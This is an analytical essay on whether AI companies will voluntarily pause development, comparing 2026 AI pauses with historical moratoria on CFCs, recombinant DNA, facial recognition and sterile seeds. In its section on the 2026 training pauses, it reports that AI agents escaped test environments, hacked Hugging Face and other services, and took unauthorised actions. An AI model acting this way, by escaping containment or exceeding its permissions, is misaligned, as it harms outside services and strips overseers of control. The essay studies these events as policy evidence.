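Because the leading American companies are close together, a pause based on Anthropic's lead would probably be short. A pause to match competitors depends on all of them being careful, so a single reckless one would release Anthropic from it. The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic previously promised to stop first, but its position is now closer to that of a company in the two-company game that pauses only when it is confident about its rival.

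The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate does not settle whether Anthropic has reached its threshold, because the policy counts progress across all capabilities and compares it with the fastest sustained progress before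 AI contributed much to research. But the estimate is close enough to the threshold that the definition matters, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic softened the appendix slightly in April 2026 by adding that it might also pause in situations the table does not cover. By version 3.4, Anthropic said it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" in such cases. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because the company only has to consider a pause to keep it.

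### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics argue that Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to require a sacrifice. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

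The wording of version 3.0 supports the critics on timing. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In other words, it withdrew the promise because it expected to have to keep it, which fits the gain-and-loss rule. Anthropic had made the promise in 2023 even though competition from rivals was already the obvious objection to a unilateral pause.

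Anthropic may still be right that a pause by one company would do little good. If so, the original promise was a mistake, and anyone who trusted Anthropic because of it had a poor reason to.

A better defence is that the policy was useful despite its weak pause clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, company safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can test a safeguard that legislators later require of everyone, even if it would never be willing to stop on its own. That is a reason to want such policies, but not a reason to rely on them for a pause.

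### Pause clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI itself would judge which projects qualified.

Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version requires the company to halt further development of a model at the highest level, "Critical", until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

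Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 that it would pause development or release, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. By the time Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, all three companies had made their safety policies depend partly on what their rivals did.

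Some company leaders have said they would pause if others did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In June, Anthropic proposed "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. It would be loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties and include a credible way for the leading laboratories to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

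These statements commit the speakers to little, because no one has to act until the others do. They are still useful because, if sincere, they show that the leaders would prefer a joint pause to a race but lack confidence in one another.

Amodei has also promised to stop under a condition that does not depend on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders cannot check.

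### Google's weapons pledge

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons shows how a company can end a restriction on use without breaching it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violated international norms and weapons. It said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

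The pledge had some effect. Google let the Maven contract expire, and in October 2018 it stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but it also lacked some certifications the contract required.

Google removed the list in February 2025, after more than six and a half years. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In July the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

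The pledge had no ending condition and nobody outside Google could enforce it, so its survival depended on Google's view of its own interests. Google had more to gain from military work than in 2018. It also probably risked less by dropping the pledge, because employees had less power to object. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 of them after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. Google and Anthropic gave up promises within about a year of each other, and both cited competitors.

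### How companies score on their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) tried to measure how well AI companies keep their promises more generally. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023, using a detailed rubric and counting only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The average was only 17 percent for protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and 11 companies scored zero on that commitment.

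A company may score zero on that scale only because it keeps its security arrangements secret, which can be sensible. The scores therefore reflect what outsiders can verify better than what companies do. None of the eight commitments was a promise to pause, so the study isn't direct evidence of whether a company would keep one.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the written policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies specified the capability level at which they would pause development. The study graded promises rather than conduct, but without a stated level, nobody can tell whether a company has kept going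 past the point where it should have stopped.

### GPT-2 and the people who rebuilt it

OpenAI was the first prominent AI company to hold back a finished language model. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of passable prose. It released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

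OpenAI built GPT-2 by applying a known method on a larger scale, and had published a description of it. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built a copy of the full model and planned to release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing.

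In practice, the hold therefore lasted about six months. That may have been enough time for researchers to study the risks and for the field to discuss how to publish such models, as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no product to sell in 2019.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

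About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. An Anthropic product manager called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic had more control over its hold than OpenAI had in 2019. OpenAI was deciding whether to publish a file that people could copy indefinitely, whereas Anthropic runs Claude on computers it controls and can choose who uses it and for what. It could therefore keep earning money from some customers while refusing others, and later sell a restricted version to everyone. Customers could easily see that the model was not on general sale, but not how much Anthropic's own staff used it.

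Epoch's estimate suggests that the two months were useful. If rivals kept to the trend, the hold gave defenders time to work on repairing software before other companies built models as good at attacking it. But extending the hold would have had diminishing value, because those companies would have been catching up.

### The training pauses of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. Anthropic disclosed that month that its agents had also taken unauthorised actions. Both companies then stopped some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They thought this training had taught their models to break rules in pursuit of a task.

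| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July hack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks, though the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI's Astra model, from 7 August | Work that did not meet stricter security rules | Work that met them | Until each piece of work met the rules |
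| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks for most of it |
| Anthropic, from November | The first stage of training for its next model | Sale of its current models | At least six weeks |

The pause on Astra is the clearest case of a written clause taking effect. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it slowed development as its framework required. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face hack. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier AI company had committed to slowing development of one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had removed a similar clause less than six months earlier.

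The clause did not stop all work. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it moved safety research on Astra to more secure systems first and resumed other work as it met the new rules. The company reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The hold was brief, and by October an engineer was using GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter from the Napoleonic wars, AFP reported.

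The two-week pause was also too short to fix the security problem that had prompted it. In September OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure test environment, and the company paused training a second time because its earlier repairs had not been enough (Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

Outsiders learned about most of this after the fact. On 14 August Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably already paused some training by then, but did not announce this until 1 September (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). The statements are compatible because Anthropic had stopped only some kinds of training. Still, a rival deciding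 in mid-August whether to slow down would have been misled about what Anthropic was doing.

That makes it hard to say that either company followed the other. Each had its own incident to deal with. Some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees that both companies had endorsed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who runs a non-profit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

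### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's next pause came before anything had gone wrong. On 30 November, Amodei announced a six-week delay in training, though several news outlets described it as a delayed release. He also reported that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The limit on staff use is unusual because it slows a company's research as well as its sales.

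Anthropic's training delay is due to end in January, but Amodei said the company would extend it if its progress on safety was unsatisfactory by then. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to projects that include alignment. This is stronger evidence of a real slowdown than the date alone, since those employees can't easily do both jobs. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators from METR and other organisations work inside the company with access like an employee's. They could presumably tell whether training had begun, which partly addresses the August problem.

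The cost of the delay is unclear. Amodei called the delay a significant concession, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, ABC News reports, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Investors may have been reacting to something else, such as rumours of a breakthrough in cryptography. If they were reacting to the delay, they did not expect it to hurt profits much.

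Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry, doubts Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record shows its willingness to sacrifice revenue. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Amodei's case for acting alone rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few such conversations, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. A pause could plausibly spread this way, because frontier companies compete hard for the same few researchers. Mowshowitz calls it "a cool dynamic" but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate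 how much the practice mattered. He also objects that by competing for the lead, Anthropic pushes others to build more powerful systems faster.

OpenAI's leaders responded the same day with their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. They propose a common rule rather than a matching pause. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

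Amodei proposes that every company wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The wait he proposes is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying itself (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This difference makes sense for a company that fears falling behind if it waits alone, but it also shows how much of the slowdown Anthropic wants depends on its rivals.

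### Withheld findings in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. The companies withheld knowledge rather than a model. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

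According to a summary on Digg, the New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no such pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping anyone develop new attacks. The hold therefore covers publication and use, but not the research that the agency reportedly asked them to pause.

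The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid, which makes this announcement more credible than most company statements. The hold did not require either company to give up a product, and it is easy to justify because banks, governments and websites need time to replace vulnerable systems, and publishing an attack would immediately help criminals.

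Secrecy may not last, though, because two companies reached such results independently. Others can also infer from the announcement that there is something to find, much as Soviet physicists did from the missing papers on fission. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. Google DeepMind, which is not a party to the joint statement, had announced a month earlier that its agents had found two weaknesses in an older form of encryption.

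## Whether the cases support an argument for AI pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, which already shows that an AI company can stop for a few weeks. Advocates of a pause need older cases, such as that of a chemical company in the 1980s, to support the harder claims that a company might stop for a year or more at real cost and that stopping would achieve something.

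One genuine case is enough to prove that a voluntary moratorium is possible. To show that one is likely, we would need to know what share of companies in a similar position stopped. We can't estimate that from the three famous cases, because people picked them because somebody stopped. Even a fair sample of three would be weak evidence. If only 37 percent of companies in that position stop, three companies picked at random will all have stopped about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

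It is harder still to prove that a particular method works, such as an open letter or one company's example, because the older cases rarely allow a comparison with what would have happened without it. Amazon might have stopped selling facial recognition to police in June 2020 even if IBM had not written its letter.

People who cite these cases in favour of a voluntary AI pause seldom spell out the whole argument. It needs five premises:

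1. Companies have stopped profitable activities.
2. They chose to stop.
3. Their halts lasted long enough to matter.
4. Rivals followed them or left the gap unfilled.
5. AI resembles the older cases in the respects that made this happen.

### Companies have stopped profitable activities

DuPont is the best example of a company giving up a profitable technology, since demand for CFCs was growing when it announced that it would phase them out. A sceptic will answer that none of the companies gave up much. Selling facial recognition to American police seems to have brought Amazon and Microsoft very little income, and DuPont expected to earn more from its substitutes for CFCs. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had no products on sale.

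Companies don't know in advance what stopping will cost, so DuPont and 3M both took a risk. DuPont committed to stopping when its main substitute was at least five years from the market, and some of the customers it was counting on never bought the new chemicals. 3M was the world's dominant producer of the group of chemicals it gave up.

DuPont was risking only one product line among many, though. If it still had about a quarter of the $3 billion world CFC market in 1988, CFCs brought in roughly $750 million a year, a little over 2 percent of its total sales of more than $30 billion. The premise is true if it means that large companies have risked a small part of their revenue.

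### They chose to stop

These companies were all under pressure, Amazon from nationwide protests, 3M from the EPA, and DuPont from a treaty that already required it to cut production by half. If a company stops because it expects a law, calling the halt voluntary may be too generous.

However, Amazon and DuPont did have a choice, since other companies faced the same pressure and carried on. Clearview kept selling to police, and the French producer Atochem opposed the Montreal Protocol until the end of the negotiations.

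Pressure on the companies still affects what their moratoria are a precedent for. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) looks at three other technologies and concludes that social norms restrain companies most strongly when they support an enforceable regulation. For example, Pfizer could have tested its covid vaccine sooner by defying American regulators and deliberately infecting volunteers, but Korzekwa thinks it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived.

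An AI company breaks no comparable norm by training a larger model. The older cases therefore give reason to expect a pause when a government is ready to impose one or the public is angry, but they are poor evidence that companies will pause out of conscience alone.

### The halts lasted long enough to matter

How long a pause needs to last depends on its purpose. The biologists held a meeting and agreed on safety rules within seven months, but it took years of further experiments to show that their fears were exaggerated.

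The halts that have lasted longest are also among the cheapest. Amazon and Microsoft have kept theirs going for more than six years because resuming would earn them little. The AI pauses of 2026 affected the companies' central work, and most lasted weeks. This suggests that a company cannot afford a halt that is both long and expensive.

A short halt can still be worthwhile if it gives enough time to finish a specific task. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale for about two months while selected organisations repaired their software. By contrast, OpenAI's two-week pause ended before the company had fixed the security problem that prompted it. Nobody knows how long alignment will take. Amodei would like an extra year or two for it, and one year is equal to nearly nine six-week delays.

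### Rivals followed or left the gap unfilled

The cases give the least support to the claim that one company's withdrawal can stop a technology from being used. American police had many other suppliers of facial recognition, and DuPont built its own PFOA plant when 3M stopped supplying it. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology concludes that voluntary moratoria by researchers "have rarely, if ever, proven sufficient", especially once a technology has left the laboratory.

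The best evidence that innovation often doesn't move elsewhere when one country restricts it comes from *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an AI Impacts essay on technologies that regulation has slowed. The essay argues that most of an industry's new ideas come from one or a few cities, and that these clusters are hard to rebuild. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. Countries that build nuclear power stations today still use reactor designs from before 1970, which the essay links to the effect of American regulation on research worldwide.

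Rivals may therefore be unable to fill the gap even if they want to. But these examples concern rules that bind a whole country's industry. When a single company stops, a domestic competitor can hire its engineers and sign up its customers. The argument supports a pause by all the leading American developers, but it gives very little support to a pause by Anthropic alone.

Each of these four premises is true of at least one case, but no case meets all four. DuPont gave up a profitable product for good and its rivals eventually did too, but it had a better product coming and a treaty to bind the others. Most biologists complied with the 1974 moratorium, but they had no sales to lose. Microsoft acted without a law and has kept its moratorium for years, but it lost no customers and other vendors kept selling.

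### AI is similar in the respects that matter

| | Police facial recognition, 2020 | CFCs, 1988 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Hardly needed | In development, with higher expected profits | Other DNA research | None for a more capable model, but companies can keep selling current ones |
| Capable actors | Many vendors | At least thirteen producers | A handful of laboratories, soon many more | A handful of leading developers, with others months behind |
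| Share of company income | Negligible for those that stopped, most of it for some that did not | About 2 percent at DuPont | None | Nearly all at Anthropic and OpenAI, less at Google |
| Visibility of a breach | Low | Fairly high, through production reports | Fairly high, once someone published | Low from outside, higher for evaluators with inside access |
| Evidence of harm | Documented errors | Measured ozone loss | Speculative | Documented incidents, but disputed forecasts of catastrophe |
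| State rivalry | Little | Commercial rivalry with Europe | Soviet weapons programme, secret at the time | Strong, between the United States and China |

Lost income is clearly a bigger obstacle to a pause in AI than it was to the earlier moratoria. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their models for income. In this respect they resemble Clearview and Cognitec, which depended on facial recognition and kept selling it, more than they resemble Amazon in 2020. The investors who bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November presumably expect it to keep building better models.

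No safer product can replace a more capable AI model the way HFC-134a replaced CFCs in refrigerators. But an AI company that pauses training can keep selling its existing models. Anthropic's delay in November did not take any model off the market. A training pause therefore costs less at first than withdrawing a product would, but the cost rises once rivals release something better.

Korzekwa notes that the construction of a nuclear power station in the United States soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look much the same as one updating a search engine. AI Impacts is more optimistic about monitoring, because the leading models need so much expensive computing equipment that regulators could keep track of it. The two views are compatible, since an inspector might know where every large data centre is without knowing what each one is doing. Evaluators who work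 inside a company, as METR's have at Anthropic, could help to establish what its data centres are being used for.

The evidence of harm is stronger for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. The biologists of 1974 could not point to any accident with the technique, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Such incidents can influence opinion for a long time. Korzekwa observes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima accident, and opponents of trials that deliberately infect volunteers cite the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. It is unclear how much these events changed people's minds and how much they gave existing opponents a memorable example. Someone can also accept everything OpenAI disclosed about the July hack and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe.

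Rivalry between states makes a pause harder but does not always prevent one. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Sweden, for example, had the technical ability to build a bomb by the late 1950s and formally gave up its programme in 1968. But the United States and the Soviet Union, which led the race, kept their weapons, and an AI pause would have to start with the countries or companies leading in AI.

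An AI pause may be better placed than the older moratoria because AI has few leading developers and a concentrated supply of chips. American government testers evaluated nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and any competent chemical company could make the common CFCs. AI Impacts points out that several stages of the chip supply chain each have only one or a few companies that can do cutting-edge work. The closest parallel is 1974, when biologists who wanted the enzyme EcoRI often had to get it from people who had signed the letter.

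The bottleneck in chip supply would mostly help a government enforce a pause. A developer that pauses voluntarily cannot control where its supplier sends chips. The bottleneck could also weaken if better algorithms let developers build powerful models with fewer chips, though AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow during a long pause as money and talent move to other industries.

A partial pause may also work less well for AI than for most other technologies, whose harm grows with the amount in use. If nine of ten equal producers of a chemical stop making it, 90 percent of the new pollution stops. But Korzekwa warns that a single AI system might endanger everyone. If so, a pause by nine of ten developers could achieve far less than 90 percent of what a complete pause would.

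The older cases do not support an argument for a unilateral AI pause, because AI lacks most of the conditions that made stopping easy in those cases. They offer more support for a pause under a common rule, which would be easier to enforce because there are few developers and chip suppliers.

### Remembered and forgotten cases

People who think a pause is possible tend to cite technologies that were stopped, while those who think it isn't cite technologies that spread anyway. In his book *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, looks mainly at general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity and concludes that "proliferation is the default". Human cloning, the first example in the 2023 pause letter, would have suggested the opposite.

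The choice of cases can make voluntary moratoria seem more common than they are. Suppose campaigners asked 200 companies to give up a profitable product, and 10 did. Because those 10 made headlines, writers remember 8 of them, but they remember only 12 of the 190 companies that ignored the campaigners. Companies then seem to stop 40 percent of the time (8 out of 20), but the true rate is 5 percent (10 out of 200).

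The error can also make stopping look rarer than it is. Suppose that 60 of the 200 companies stopped, mostly by dropping a product before anyone had heard of it, and that writers remember 6 of these and 70 of the 140 that carried on. In the 76 remembered cases, companies stopped about 8 percent of the time, but the true figure is 30 percent.

Maas is mainly concerned about this second error. History books give prominence to new weapons and failed treaties but barely mention technologies that nobody built. People who do come across one often assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had seen any chance of success.

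A biased selection of cases can also mislead people about causes. If every company that stopped had faced protests, protests may look like the reason, even though many companies that carried on may have faced them too. NEC and Clearview are useful comparisons because they kept selling through the protests of 2020.

### Surveys of technological restraint

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to find out whether and why restraint happens, but it can't show how often, because nobody counts the cases in which people went ahead.

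The project's list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three investigated cases:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | International organisations and large countries | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
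| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the covid pandemic | Boards get blamed for approving a harmful trial but not for blocking a useful one |

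The figures for geoengineering and vaccine trials are far larger than anything at stake in facial recognition or CFCs. But all three estimates measure losses to society, and a company is tempted only by what it could earn. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. For instance, an earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. The temptation in these cases could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

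None of the three cases involved a company withdrawing a product it was already selling. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case that it has not investigated. CFCs might not qualify, since DuPont expected to gain from stopping.

The geoengineering case also shows how fragile a norm among scientists can be. For decades few researchers worked on the subject. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a prominent paper about it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

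In a comment on an online forum, Maas described a longlist of about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which needed much more analysis. The examples in Verfassungsblog include an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Most involve governments or armed forces, which do not answer to shareholders.

Many of the cases have little to do with caution. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas acknowledges that some projects ended because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. Maas also identifies three features that seem to have supported restraint when one country or organisation held back alone: a long and uncertain development path with nothing to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the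 technology. Maas considers all three weak or absent in AI. For companies, the most important difference is that AI developers have been earning money from each generation of models while they build the next.

A researcher who has taken part in AI protests compared protests against six technologies (geoengineering, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, fossil fuels, CFCs and genetically modified crops) to estimate how much the protests mattered. The researcher judged that protests raised the chance of Europe's halt on approving new modified crops in the late 1990s by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of the first national CFC bans by 5 to 25 points.

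These are the researcher's personal judgements, based on a few hours' reading for most of the cases. The researcher also looked for technologies that had been restrained and where protests might have helped, so the comparison can't show how often protests fail. It is still evidence against the idea that corporate lobbying always wins, because European opponents of genetically modified crops defeated a well-funded industry without any disaster to point to.

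A better survey would choose its cases by how they began. It could list every company that received a credible scientific warning about its main product, then record what each one did. None of these surveys does this. The obvious candidates are not encouraging. Tobacco companies, for example, kept selling cigarettes for decades after scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer.

### Monsanto's sterile seeds

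In 1999, under public pressure, the American seed and chemical company Monsanto pledged not to commercialize sterile-seed technology, which could have made farmers permanently dependent on it. No one has found Monsanto breaking that pledge, so the case at first seems to be the precedent that advocates of an AI pause need.

The technology, which opponents called "Terminator", was a set of genetic changes that would make a crop's seeds sterile. Farmers could sell or eat the harvest, but saved seed would not grow, so they would have to buy more each year. More than a billion people in developing countries rely on saved seed, according to a magazine article quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*.

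In April 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell any technology of this general type until an independent review was complete, a moratorium with an ending condition. On 4 October its chief executive went further in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shapiro, 1999), committing not to commercialise sterile seeds at all. He left open the possibility of a different method that would switch off only the engineered trait and leave the seed fertile.

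The same letter shows how little Monsanto was giving up. Monsanto did not own any sterile-seed technology, but expected to acquire one by merging with Delta & Pine Land, a cotton seed company that had developed it with the US Department of Agriculture. Shapiro called the technology's usefulness "speculative" and said it was at least five years from any possible sale. Meanwhile, Graham points out in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle* that Monsanto's image and share price were suffering. The company also had a partial substitute in hybrid seed, which many farmers already bought new every year because saved hybrid seed produces poor crops. Monsanto may well have gained more than it lost by making the promise.

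The wording of Monsanto's pledge later became narrower, as Amazon's had. The company's 2005 report on its pledges said that it would not sell sterile seeds "in food crops". When campaigners objected, its director of public policy apologised in February 2006 for the confusion and wrote that the company stood by its commitment not to use methods that result in sterile seeds, adding "Period." The emails appear in a release from ETC Group (2006), a campaign group that did not believe the change was an accident and reported that a Monsanto representative had described the policy in the same narrow way in January.

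The phrase "in food crops" mattered more six months later, in August 2006, when Monsanto agreed again to buy Delta & Pine Land after failing to complete the earlier merger (US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2007)). Delta & Pine Land was the world's largest cotton seed company and had long vowed to sell sterile seeds, and cotton is not mainly a food crop. ETC Group's *Monsanto's Takeover of D&PL* noted in 2007 that the phrase was still in the published pledge. It also appears in a later version quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours biotechnology. But the site also reports that nobody has ever planted sterile seeds commercially and that the original patents have expired.

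Rivals did not commercialize Terminator technology either. AstraZeneca made the same promise in 1999, although its successor, Syngenta, went on to control at least six patents on the technology, according to *New Terminator patent goes to Syngenta* by GMWatch, another campaign site. Delta & Pine Land was the rival most likely to commercialize it until Monsanto bought the company.

Governments also helped. In 2000 the members of a United Nations treaty on biodiversity recommended that countries not approve sterile seeds for sale until strict scientific assessments had shown how to use them safely (Convention on Biological Diversity, *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)*). The recommendation left companies free to continue their research (George, Danciu and colleagues, *A bumpy road ahead for genetic biocontainment*, 2024), and it did not bind the United States, which has never joined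 the treaty. But it discouraged sales in the developing countries where farmers save the most seed, the markets where sterile seeds would have been most valuable.

Monsanto's promise therefore does well on choice, duration and rivals, but fails on profit. It suggests that a company can give up a technology for decades if it does so before customers, staff and investors depend on it. For AI, this supports early promises to give up particular capabilities or uses that nobody sells yet. It offers little support for a halt to training, because AI companies already rely on training for their income.

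### Two conclusions the cases support

Restraint on technology can work, contrary to what fatalists claim. The United States started and finished almost no new nuclear power stations in the 45 years after 1978. Few people in 1978 would have expected this, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Nobody sells sterile seeds, and CFC production has almost ended. The only researcher known to have edited the genes of human embryos and let them develop into babies went to prison in China.

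Some of Suleyman's examples of failure are encouraging for advocates of a delay. The Ottoman Empire had no printing presses of its own until 1727, and Japan's rulers kept most foreign technology out for more than two centuries. Both eventually gave way, but a pause of one or two years would need to hold for far less time. AI Impacts adds that successful bans on frightening technologies take a concerted effort.

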